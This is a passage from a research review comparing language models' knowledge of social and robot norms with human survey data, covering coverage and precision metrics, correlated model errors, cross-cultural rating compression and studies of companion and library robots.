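coverage = (number of norms in both H and M) / (number of norms in H)

precision = (number of norms in both H and M) / (number of norms in M)

weighted coverage = (sum of w<sub>h</sub> over norms in both H and M) / (sum of w<sub>h</sub> over all norms in H)

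Coverage, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of the common human norms that the model named. Precision is the share of the model's norms that people commonly named. Weighted coverage gives more credit for a norm that most people mention than for one that only a few do.

In the invented example below, visitors list what a library robot should do, and a model produces a short list and a long one.

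| Norm for the robot | Visitors who named it | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak quietly | 80% | yes | yes |
| Help people find books | 60% | yes | yes |
| Keep out of people's way | 40% | no | yes |
| Return books to the shelves | 20% | no | yes |
| Greet every visitor | 0% | yes | yes |
| Report damaged books to staff | 0% | no | yes |
| Keep borrowing records private | 0% | no | yes |
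| Identify itself as a robot | 0% | no | yes |
| **Coverage** | | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| **Precision** | | 2/3 = 67% | 4/8 = 50% |
| **Weighted coverage** | | 140/200 = 70% | 200/200 = 100% |

The longer list covers every common norm but has lower precision. The better list depends on how the designer will use it. If library staff will review the list by hand, extra items take them a few minutes, but a missing norm may go unnoticed. If the robot will act on the list directly, an extra item such as greeting every visitor aloud is a real problem.

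Precision equally penalizes norms that people reject and norms that they accept but didn't think to list. Visitors may not want the robot to greet everyone, but most would presumably agree that it should keep their borrowing records private. Researchers can distinguish the two by showing people the unmatched norms and asking whether they agree, as in the yes-or-no experiment above. Because people also say yes to many norms borrowed from other settings, the list should include some of those for comparison.

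Judging a model's score requires knowing how well a person would do, which can be estimated from the consensus figures. An average consensus of 37% on the ten most common prescriptions means that participants named an average of 3.7 of them in a minute, and for prohibitions the figure is 2.7. A model could easily beat that by writing thirty norms, so it should have the same limit on length as people or be compared with a group. The shares that Sarathy and colleagues report imply that one person names about 3.4 of the seven most common library permissions and that five people together name about 6.5, if their answers are independent. The real figures are probably a little lower, because the same small sample determined which seven norms were the most common. Even so, asking five visitors to list norms for a minute may be an alternative to using a model's list.

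The weights have to come from people, because repeated runs of a model are not a substitute for the human shares. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words beginning with a given letter, and found that repeated runs of one model do not vary the way different people do. If all 50 runs of a model include "speak quietly", the model is consistent, but some visitors might not think of that norm.

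### NORMBANK: a model's drafts and people's labels

Asking people to respond to a model's drafts takes less effort than collecting lists from scratch, and researchers were already doing this several years ago. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024), a review of research on norms for groups of interacting programs, describes a shift from training models on norms that people had annotated to prompting models for new ones. *NORMBANK* (Ziems et al., 2023) dates from early in this shift.

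The researchers started with 129 settings, drawn from a database of common concepts and a collection of annotated movie scenes. GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old, completed phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:", which gave an average of 5.5 roles per setting. It then listed behaviors for each setting and role. The researchers also asked for unexpected behaviors, so that the list would not contain only typical ones. After automatic and manual filtering, about 113 behaviors per setting remained.

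Crowdworkers in the United States then specified when each behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected in its setting. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is still checking in. The workers supplied both the conditions and the labels, so they did more than approve or reject drafts. The resulting 155,000 norms cover 70,215 situations.

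The outside evaluators, who found only 55% of the labels fully correct, rated the conditions higher. They judged that the conditions could all hold at once in 82.5% of cases and that 72.9% of them helped express a real social expectation. These rates are for the finished entries, so they do not show how often people would accept GPT-3's unedited drafts. When a later version of GPT-3 wrote the conditions itself, the evaluators judged 61% of its situations correct, slightly more than for the human entries, but Ziems and colleagues found its answers more stereotypical. GPT-3 scored higher on word-level precision and lower on word-level recall than a smaller model they had trained on *NORMBANK*, a trade-off like the one in the library example.

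Workers specifying a condition could pick a value from a menu or type their own, and how often they typed is an indirect sign of how complete GPT-3's drafts were. They typed their own value in 9% of cases for roles and 59% for other behaviors going on at the same time. Ziems and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 covered roles well and behaviors least well. The true gaps may be larger, because picking from a menu takes less effort than typing.

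Checking a model's drafts gives evidence of whether the drafted norms are correct, but it cannot reveal norms the model never drafted. The workers could add conditions, but GPT-3 had supplied every behavior they were asked about. If it had never mentioned saving a seat with a coat in the library, *NORMBANK* would have no entry for it, however careful the workers were. The same limitation applies when newer models write the drafts. For *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (2024), a dataset of Iranian social norms, Claude drafted the norms, and three native Farsi speakers edited them and removed irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical ones. Claude's drafts were more specific to Iran than those of two competing models, but the procedure could not show which Iranian norms were missing.

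### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared norms listed by a model with norms that people listed freely, for either human or robot behavior. In the closest work, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in China and the United States about what a home robot should do in various scenarios (*Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*), but participants selected an action instead of writing their own. Strimling and colleagues obtained accurate predictions, but only for human behavior and for acts that the researchers supplied, so a model could do very well on that task and still write a poor list.

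*Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) gives some reason to suspect a gap of this kind. In its test items, a model must use a norm about physical objects to work out which object a person means. Models did not do consistently well unless the prompt stated the norms. Perhaps they failed to bring up norms they could use once they saw them, much as people recognize norms that they don't list. They may also have struggled with the reasoning for other reasons.

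A direct comparison for the library robot would have to start with the library's own visitors and staff. They and the model should get the same description of the robot, including its physical abilities, and separate groups should list prescriptions, permissions and prohibitions. Around 100 people per question would be sensible, because the standard error for a norm that 32% of people name is about 11 percentage points with 17 people and about 5 with 100. Another group should answer the same questions about a human librarian, because otherwise a model could score well by copying the norms for librarians without anyone noticing.

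The coders should not know which answers came from people. The researchers should report scores at several list lengths and compare them with the scores of small groups of visitors. New participants could then judge the norms that only the model listed, mixed with those that only people listed and some from other settings. The human lists also need to be new. The library permissions of Sarathy and colleagues have been public since 2017, so a model that reproduces them may have been trained on them.

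## Survey ratings of everyday behavior by people

Researchers have studied ratings of named acts much more thoroughly than lists. Two studies by one Stockholm group compare models with large surveys, one in the United States and one in 90 societies. The surveys asked only about people's behavior, such as laughing, eating or using a phone, so the results don't show what anyone would accept from a robot. They are still the best measurements of what models know about settings, because the surveys cover the same behaviors in many places.

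### 555 scenarios in the United States

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviors, such as arguing, crying and working on a laptop, with 15 situations, such as a church, an elevator and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. By coincidence, 555 Americans rated them. The researchers recruited the raters in January 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and aimed for a balance of gender, age, political views and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios on the 0–9 appropriateness scale.

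In 2025 the researchers gave the same scenarios to four models. The prompt told the model to imagine that people from the United States had rated the scenario, and to reply with only an estimate of their average rating, to up to two decimals. It also explained how to read the phrases, so that "writing on a bus" meant writing during the ride, not on the bus's surface. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged the answers.

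| Model | R² | MAE (0–9 scale) | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The result hardly changes in the last column, which is the fairer comparison with individuals because participants could only answer in whole numbers. The R² values are high, but they include obvious contrasts, such as fighting in church versus reading in the park. The design extends one that two psychologists published in 1974, so the models' training data may have included older American ratings of this kind.

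Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, including 4.25 and 6.75 with little in between, so it rarely rated an act just above the middle of the scale. Strimling and colleagues suspect that this clustering limits how precisely its estimates can match people's ratings.

### Whether the different questions matter

The last two columns of the table compare models that predicted the average rating with participants who gave their own ratings. This difference affects only those columns, not the models' R² or MAE, which compare predicted averages with actual averages.

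Strimling and colleagues support their view that such ratings mainly report a shared standard by citing research on pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think. They take it as evidence that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgments. But pluralistic ignorance can arise only if a person's own view is distinct from their belief about other people's views, so this research also counts against treating the two questions as one. *Intersubjective culture*, a review of research on how people perceive their own culture, also distinguishes beliefs about what is widespread from personal values.

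Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, goes further than the researchers and calls the contest rigged in favor of humans, because the typical human answer counts as the right one. But this favors humans only as a group, since a single participant's view may be unusual.

The defense therefore seems too strong, but the models' lead does not depend on it. The models still led in the follow-up study, where people also estimated the average.

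### Where the models went wrong

Strimling and colleagues list the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's ratings were furthest from people's average, and show how far the other models' ratings were from that average on the same ten. Some of these scenarios appear below, where a minus sign means that the model rated the act as less appropriate than people did.

| Act by a person | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
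|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

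The researchers offer what they call speculative explanations for three of these errors. For reading in church, they suggest that the models took the phrase to mean private reading during a service, while people thought of hymns and scripture. For kissing at the movies, they point to the one-sided picture in books and films mentioned earlier. For mumbling at the movies, they think the models' ratings reflected its usual bad reputation and missed that it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

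None of these conjectures has been tested directly, although tests would be easy to run. The prompt forbade comments, so the answers don't show which kind of reading a model assumed. Asking separately about "reading a hymn book in church" and "reading a novel in church" would show whether the ambiguity caused the error. GPT-5 rated reading in church about 8, well above people's average, which fits the ambiguity explanation if it assumed scripture while some participants were thinking of novels.

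The researchers do not discuss another pattern in the list. In seven of the ten scenarios, people's average was between 4.0 and 5.4, close to the middle of the scale, while GPT-4.5's estimate was either above 7.3 or, for mumbling, 1.27. An average near the middle often means people disagreed or understood the phrase differently, but GPT-4.5 answered as if there were a clear verdict. It may have been estimating the most common opinion instead of the average, though this can't be confirmed from the published averages.

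### Why several models are not several opinions

Asking several models and taking the majority answer or the average catches such errors only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. On these ten scenarios, the other three models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' signed errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), with a mean of 0.49.

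A small part of this correlation comes from noise in the human data. If people's average rating for a scenario is too low by chance, every model will seem to have rated that scenario too high. Given the standard error of the averages, this accounts for roughly 0.1 of each correlation, so most of each correlation reflects errors that the models actually share.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper about solving competition mathematics by majority vote, gives a formula for how much shared errors cost. If N answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only as much as this number of independent answers:

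N<sub>eff</sub> = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.49, four models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about two. By the same reasoning, the average of the four models' estimates of the ratings should have an MAE of about 0.61 if their errors are normally distributed and have no common offset. GPT-4.5 alone had an MAE of 0.68, and four models with independent errors would reach about 0.39. Averaging therefore helps a little, as the follow-up study also found.

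A majority vote has the same problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof that, when errors are correlated, the vote's error rate never falls below a certain floor, however many models take part. In the simple case where all models have the same accuracy α and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the floor is

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. For models that each label 85% of acts correctly, with ρ = 0.49, the floor is about 7%. In practice a vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

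So agreement between models is weaker evidence to a designer than it appears. All four models rated mumbling at the movies below 2, for example, but people's average rating was 4. Choosing only good models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. The ratings fit the finding about accuracy, since the two models with the smallest MAE had the most similar errors and the two with the largest MAE had the least similar. They do not fit the finding about developers, since the two OpenAI models' errors were no more alike than those of most other pairs.

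Adding people to a group of judges may improve its accuracy more than adding models. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts) studied judgments of headlines chosen to provoke bias. Majority voting raised people's accuracy from 55% to 61.1%, but models' accuracy only from 61% to 65.2%. Groups that mixed people with the strongest models did better than strong models alone, but averaging people and models together did not. People gained more because their mistakes differ more from one another, and this seems likely to apply to library manners too, though the task is very different.

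### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models know how norms differ between countries, which the American study can't show. They used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations, including a library, a funeral and a bus. People answered in local languages on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers first asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating for each society and scenario. They then registered two of their findings as predictions and tested them on three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt was almost the same as in the American study, with the name of the society added.

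All four models understated cultural differences (compression) and made mistakes about which societies are stricter, which lowered the correlation across societies.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between societies, as a share of the survey's | 49% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| Correlation across societies, averaged over scenarios | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
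| Correlation across scenarios, averaged over societies | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Differences between scenarios, as a share of the survey's | 158% | 142% | 133% | 151% |
| MAE within a society, in scale points | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Signed offset, in scale points | −0.32 | −0.64 | −0.19 | −0.44 |

Random variation in the survey samples makes societies look more different than they are, but it explains little of the compression. After the researchers removed it, the models' differences between societies were still only 47% to 54% as large as the survey's. Other distortions are harder to rule out, because the samples were not nationally representative and the survey used 41 translations of the questionnaire. If ratings in two countries differ partly because a phrase sounds harsher in one language, a model that misses that part of the difference has not misjudged a norm. Still,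 three measures of values from the same survey, such as belief in God, correlate between 0.73 and 0.85 with representative surveys, so the samples capture a good deal of real cultural difference.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which presents the survey, describes the variation between societies as relatively small. People nearly everywhere rank the acts in a similar order, so a model's ratings could correlate well with those in each country even if it ignored the country's name. This explains why the correlations look contradictory. The high correlations within societies show knowledge of what acts and places have in common across the world, and only the correlations across societies test knowledge of a particular culture.

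The fourth row of the table shows that, within a society, the models exaggerated the differences between acts by a third to more than a half, the opposite of compression. GPT-4.5 similarly gave extreme verdicts on acts that Americans rated near the middle. Such exaggeration may also explain why GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on R² but not on MAE in the American study, since only MAE penalizes too wide a spread. All four models also rated acts as less acceptable on average than respondents did. A robot that used such estimates without correction would probably be too strict about what visitors may do.

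The models did better than a much smaller share of individuals than in the American study. Averaged over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller error than 82% of respondents, Gemini 3.1 Pro than 58%, GPT-5 than 55% and GPT-5.4 than 46%. The worst result was in one society where GPT-5.4 did better than only 2% of respondents.

GPT-5's error was 0.81 in the American study, or 9% of the length of the scale, and 0.87 in the global study, or 17% of a shorter scale. Unfamiliar cultures alone don't explain the larger relative error, because in the global study GPT-5's error for Western societies was still 0.81, or 16%. The two studies also differ in their acts, scales and respondents, and any of these could matter as much as geography.

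### Better results for vulgar acts

The models captured cultural differences better for some behaviors than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The behaviors ranked in much the same order for the other models.

To find out what the well-predicted behaviors had in common, Eriksson and colleagues used another survey question, which asked what someone who disapproved of an act would see as its main problem. Three of the answers named a concern: the act is vulgar, is inconsiderate, or lacks sense. The models were better at identifying which societies disapproved more of an act when "vulgar" made up a larger share of these three answers. The partial correlation, controlling for how much societies differed over each act, was between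 0.48 and 0.54. Neither of the other two concerns predicted better accuracy. The finding rests on only 15 behaviors, but it passed the registered test in all three newer models.

This result is less encouraging for robots in particular places, because the models did best on the kind of objection that depends least on where the act happens. According to the 2025 paper on the survey, whether people see an act as vulgar depends mostly on the act itself, and the situation accounts for only 9% of the variation. The situation accounts for 60% of the variation for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. A designer can predict without a model that a library's visitors would object to kissing in the reading room. Designers would more often ask about talking, phone calls or moving around, and the models barely distinguished one society from another for ordinary acts like these.

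### What other prompts changed

A model's estimates could be poor because it lacks knowledge of a society, or because the prompt fails to draw out knowledge it has. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether several other prompts would change the results.

**The language of the survey.** In 16 societies, the researchers prompted the models in a language that the survey had used there. Errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points, and correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The change also restored 22% to 69% of the variation between societies that the models' ratings had lacked. When Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's own language, the differences between countries in its ratings grew from 41% to 80% of the survey's, but they matched the survey's differences no better than before. Perhaps the model uses the rating scale differently in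 different languages. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner comparison, because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the measured difference between them, whether prompted in English or in Arabic.

For 30 of the scenarios, the researchers asked directly how appropriate an act was in the named society, without mentioning survey respondents. Compression ratios were 0.46 to 0.55 with this prompt and 0.39 to 0.46 with the original. Using a scale from 0 to 100 made even less difference. Telling GPT-5 to estimate the ratings of university students, who made up most of the samples, raised its correlation with the students' average ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

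The researchers also asked the models to estimate the ratings that people would have given about twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with a survey from 2000 to 2003. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. Answering "more acceptable now" every time would have been right for 56%. Listening to music on headphones became much more acceptable over those years. Without the headphone scenarios, the correlation between estimated and measured change was close to zero or slightly negative for every model but Gemini. Designers should therefore be careful about asking most of these models whether a norm has shifted.

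Eriksson and colleagues conclude that their tests cannot distinguish missing knowledge from inadequate prompting or poor use of the scale. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that simple prompting techniques improve the agreement between models and people on 144 moral scenarios in the United States and on 38 beliefs about family and gender roles in 32 countries. However, people mostly don't state or argue about the everyday norms on which models did worst in public, as they do with these opinions.

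### When the prompt names no society

Many designers would not think to name a country in the prompt. Eriksson and colleagues therefore asked each model to rate the 150 scenarios with no society mentioned, and compared the answers with its estimates for each of the 90 societies. Three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, with an average distance of 0.11 to 0.20 scale points. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. The estimates for Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close.

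The United States is not typical of the 90 societies in the models' estimates, so typicality doesn't explain why the models' neutral answers resemble it. When the researchers ranked the societies by how close the models' estimates for each were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

When a model is told nothing about the place, however, its answers reflect its own version of American norms, which differs from what Americans said in the survey. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 societies, depending on the model, in how closely its survey ratings matched these default answers. For some models, the ratings from twenty or more other societies were a better match. Someone designing a robot for a library in Ohio could easily get these default answers and mistake them for local knowledge.

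## Survey ratings of robot behavior

Surveys of robot behavior are all much smaller than the global survey of everyday norms. Researchers who study robots usually recruit a few hundred people at most, show them descriptions, pictures or videos of a robot, and write a new questionnaire each time. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that run on language models and found mostly exploratory work with widely differing methods and measures. Averaging the scores from different studies would therefore make little sense.

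The most direct comparison between models and people is Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues' *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024), which gave five language models the questions from three robot surveys with 186, 126 and 239 human participants. The strongest model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the same surveys on newer models, so the results are best read as a record of what models could do at the time. Later comparisons have used new questions.

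In each prompt, the researchers gave the model one item and told it that it was a participant in a research experiment. They therefore asked for the model's own rating, not a prediction of people's average rating. They kept the wording close to the original questionnaires and did not adjust it to improve agreement with human ratings.

### How a robot should communicate

In the first survey, people watched 16 videos of a robot. In one, it throws a box off a table while trying to grasp it. In another, it drives between two people who are talking, and they have to step back. Participants rated six possible next steps from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The robot could apologize, explain why it did what it did, say what is happening, say what it will do next, ask for help, or continue without comment. The models read short descriptions of the videos instead. GPT-4 agreed with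 people less when it received frames from the videos than when it read the descriptions.

| Model | How to communicate: average rank correlation | How to judge a behavior: average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, without instruction training | none (always the same score) | −0.08 |

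The first column averages six correlations, one for each next step, calculated across the 16 situations. GPT-4's ranged from 0.66 for continuing without comment to 0.94 for asking for help. Each correlation is imprecise because there are only 16 situations. For example, GPT-4's correlation of 0.81 for explaining why has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

These correlations show that GPT-4 could tell which situations call more strongly for an apology. They don't show whether it would choose the right next step in a given situation, because that depends on comparing an apology with the other five options. GPT-4 also ranked explaining why too high in situations where the robot had violated a norm, compared with other situations.

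### How people judge what a robot does

The other two surveys come from de Graaf and Malle, who wrote short descriptions of behaviors and varied whether a human or a robot performed them. In one, a robot nurse brings an ill boy a big present. In another, a personal assistant robot tells a managing director who wants lunch, "Not now, please." People rated how desirable and how intentional each behavior was on a scale from −5 to 5, and how surprising it was on a scale from 0 to 7. Desirability is the closest to a norm judgment, since the other two ratings concern how people interpret an act.

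The second column of the table covers the behaviors that people had judged similarly whether a human or a robot performed them. GPT-4's average of 0.83 is the mean of six correlations, three for human actors and three for robots. For robots alone, the correlations were 0.86 for desirability, 0.86 for surprisingness and 0.79 for intentionality.

These results are weaker evidence about judgments of robots than they seem, because people judged these behaviors in much the same way for robots and humans. A model that ignored the word "robot" and applied its knowledge of human conduct would have scored about as well. People judged the remaining behaviors differently for robots than for humans, and even GPT-4 mostly failed to reproduce that difference.

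A model could also score high from memory if it had seen the published ratings in training. Wachowiak and colleagues collected the data for the communication survey and did not release it until they had run the models. De Graaf and Malle's two papers were already public. In one, the ratings are transformed and in a separate table from the descriptions, which makes them hard to memorize as answers. The other lists descriptions and ratings side by side, so Wachowiak and colleagues reworded its items and tested the models again. GPT-4's average was then 0.81, almost unchanged. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was recalling ratings attached to particular sentences.

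### Ratings that are too high

GPT-4 got the order of the ratings right much more often than their level. Asked whether the robot should say what is happening or what it will do next, GPT-4 usually answered 4 or 5, while people often answered between 1 and 3 for the same situations. On average, GPT-4 rated these two actions 1.8 points higher than people did, or 45% of the scale's length.

A robot that spoke whenever these ratings were above the midpoint of 3 would comment on its actions in many situations where people would rather it worked silently. Picking the highest-rated step wouldn't solve the problem either. Suppose a library robot can't reach a book, and people rate asking for help at 4 and describing its next move at 2.5. If a model gets the first rating right but rates the second 1.8 points too high, at 4.3, the robot will describe its next move when it should ask for help.

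GPT-4 also rated robot behavior as more desirable than people did, by 1.3 points on average on a scale from −5 to 5. People saw many of these behaviors as neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Wachowiak and colleagues give two examples. In one, a robot entering an apartment building knocks out a fleeing burglar, who is soon arrested. In the other, a robot tutor grading final exams gives a student an A, which lets her pass the semester.

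Both stories end well for someone, and GPT-4 may have given too much weight to the outcome, though the study doesn't test this. People might reasonably wonder whether a robot should use force at all, or whether the student had earned the grade. A robot that did whatever its model rated above zero would do many things people are undecided about, including some, like knocking somebody out, for which a designer would want clear approval first.

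The error went the other way in the global survey of everyday norms, where all four models rated people's acts as less acceptable than respondents did. The two studies differ in the actor, the wording of the question and the age of the models, and any of these could explain the reversal. Nobody seems to have varied them one at a time, so a designer can't correct a newer model's ratings by subtracting the 1.8 or 1.3 points found in the robot study.

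### Reasoning before answering

When Wachowiak and colleagues added "Let's think step-by-step" to GPT-4's prompts, its agreement with people fell, although step-by-step prompting often improves models' answers to mathematical questions. The average correlation dropped by 0.15 for the communication survey and by 0.12 for the behaviors that people judged alike for humans and robots.

GPT-4 had sometimes skipped the reasoning or given it after the score, so the researchers also told it explicitly to give its reasons first. The result for the communication survey was still 0.15 lower than without reasoning. The researchers suggest that such ratings depend on intuition and personal preference, so no chain of logic leads to a 3 instead of a 5. This seems plausible, but they tested only one model, which had no special training in reasoning. The finding may not hold for the many current models that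 are trained to reason before they answer.

### Chores in a living room

*Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) compares models' judgments with human ratings from MANNERS-DB, a collection of simulated living-room scenes in which a robot might vacuum, carry food or start a conversation. About 15 people looked at a picture of each scene and rated the robot's possible actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The models instead read a description of the scene, with details such as the number of people in the room and the radius of the group they formed.

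The study measured error as the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives more weight to large errors than the MAE does. On 800 test items, a variant of GPT-3.5 and the smaller open model FLAN-T5 both had an RMSE of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for a program trained on ratings from the same collection. Zhang and Soh also counted an action as acceptable if most people rated it neutral or better. The GPT-3.5 variant matched this majority verdict for 73.3% of items, about as often as the average individual rater did (73.6%).

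Zhang and Soh also tested predictions of trust. People had rated how far they trusted a household robot or a self-driving car to do a task, watched it succeed or fail at other tasks, and rated their trust again. The GPT-3.5 variant predicted the second rating about as accurately as a model designed for that purpose, while FLAN-T5 did worse. Trust is a belief about what a robot can do, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the models judge what a robot may do. They caution that both language models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak at reasoning about space and numbers.

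A newer model did not clearly improve on this. *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to MannersDB+, a larger collection with 3,000 scenes, three kinds of robot and nine actions. Of the five language models tested, GPT-4o's ratings correlated best with people's, at 0.34, with an RMSE of 1.37. A small neural network trained on features of the scenes did better, with a correlation of 0.42 and an RMSE of 1.21.

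The errors of 1.37 and 0.74 are on the same five-point scale but are measured against different reference standards. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026) report in *StARS* that MannersDB+ has only about three sets of ratings per scene, from 444 people in all, who often disagree. Doğan and colleagues also seem to score the models against individual ratings, whereas Zhang and Soh apparently used averages of about 15 ratings. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.15 points, a model with an error of 0.74 against the average would have an error of √(0.74² + 1.15²), or 1.37, against individual ratings. The models in the two studies may therefore be similarly accurate.

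Noise in the ratings doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's error, since the trained network did better on the same data. The network's figures imply that the ratings have a standard deviation of at most 1.21/√(1 − 0.42²), or about 1.33 points, if both figures describe the same pooled ratings. Giving every action the average rating would then have produced an error of at most 1.33, slightly better than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o picked up some of the pattern in people's ratings, but its numbers would need calibration against human data to be useful.

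Doğan and colleagues improved their system's predictions by adding people's explanations of their ratings, such as a worry about safety, and reached a correlation of 0.52 and an RMSE of 1.10. This method requires asking the people concerned, which designers who turn to a model hope to avoid.

### What a companion robot should do first

*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and includes models from 2026. It describes 210 situations for a companion robot at home and lists the actions the robot could take in each, drawn from a set of 18 that includes comforting someone, staying quietly nearby, exploring the room and returning to the charging dock. One hundred people answered a questionnaire in Chinese, each judging about 40 situations. They marked actions as appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one the robot should do first. Seven models answered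 the same questions under 16 personality descriptions, and their answers counted as votes.

| How the robot's action is chosen | Matches the person's first choice | Person marked it appropriate | Person marked it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| The action people most often chose in other situations | 15.4% | 40.2% | 44.7% |
| Votes from GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
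| Votes from all seven models | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

A match of 41% is low partly because people disagreed so much that no single answer per situation could have matched more than 49.1% of their choices. People were also inconsistent with themselves. Each participant saw one situation twice, and only 43 of 99 made the same first choice both times. One repeated item can't show whether they were careless or undecided, but this inconsistency suggests that a model matching 41% of first choices is not far from the best match the questionnaire allows.

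The last column matters more to a designer. In about one case in nine, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a behavior that the person had explicitly marked as inappropriate. At that rate, a robot that made dozens of such choices a day would make several unwelcome ones. However, the researchers deliberately wrote situations with competing cues, so choices on an ordinary day at home would probably be easier.

Appropriateness ratings alone aren't enough to decide what a robot should do. In one example, a robot's battery is low and it has a task that requires moving in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 14 rated returning to the dock appropriate and 12 rated staying quietly with the user appropriate. When they had to choose one, 11 chose the dock and one chose to stay.

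The seven models also chose quiet companionship and similar behavior more often than people did, in 17.9% to 32.6% of cases compared with 15.4% for people. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's answers favored a more talkative robot than people's answers did. The two studies' questions are too different to show that models have changed, but a designer shouldn't assume that every model will make a robot too talkative.

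### Refusing a command

Some studies test whether a model would refuse an instruction that violates a norm. *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection* (Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek, 2024) uses eight scenarios set in places such as an office, a classroom, a pharmacy and a restaurant. In one, a colleague tells a robot supervisor to have a subordinate knock over a monitor. GPT-4 ranked five possible replies, and 100 people each judged one scenario.

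GPT-4 ranked a refusal first in all eight scenarios, and 81 of the 100 people agreed that the robot should not comply. But every command in the study was meant to violate a norm, so a model that refused everything would have done just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 can distinguish improper commands from proper ones. A library robot, for example, should obey a command to tell a noisy visitor to be quiet, even if that might embarrass him.

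People often disagreed with GPT-4 about the reason for refusing. Asked whether the robot's role, the context or both mattered most for the explanation, only 36 of 100 people chose the same answer as GPT-4, about what random guessing would give. GPT-4 tended to cite the robot's role ("a good teacher will not..."), while people often preferred facts about the situation, such as an exam being in progress. Even so, 80 of 100 rated GPT-4's preferred reply as appropriate or highly appropriate. People who disagreed with GPT-4 about whether the robot should comply rated the reply lower, averaging 3.37 on a five-point scale against 4.21 for those who agreed.

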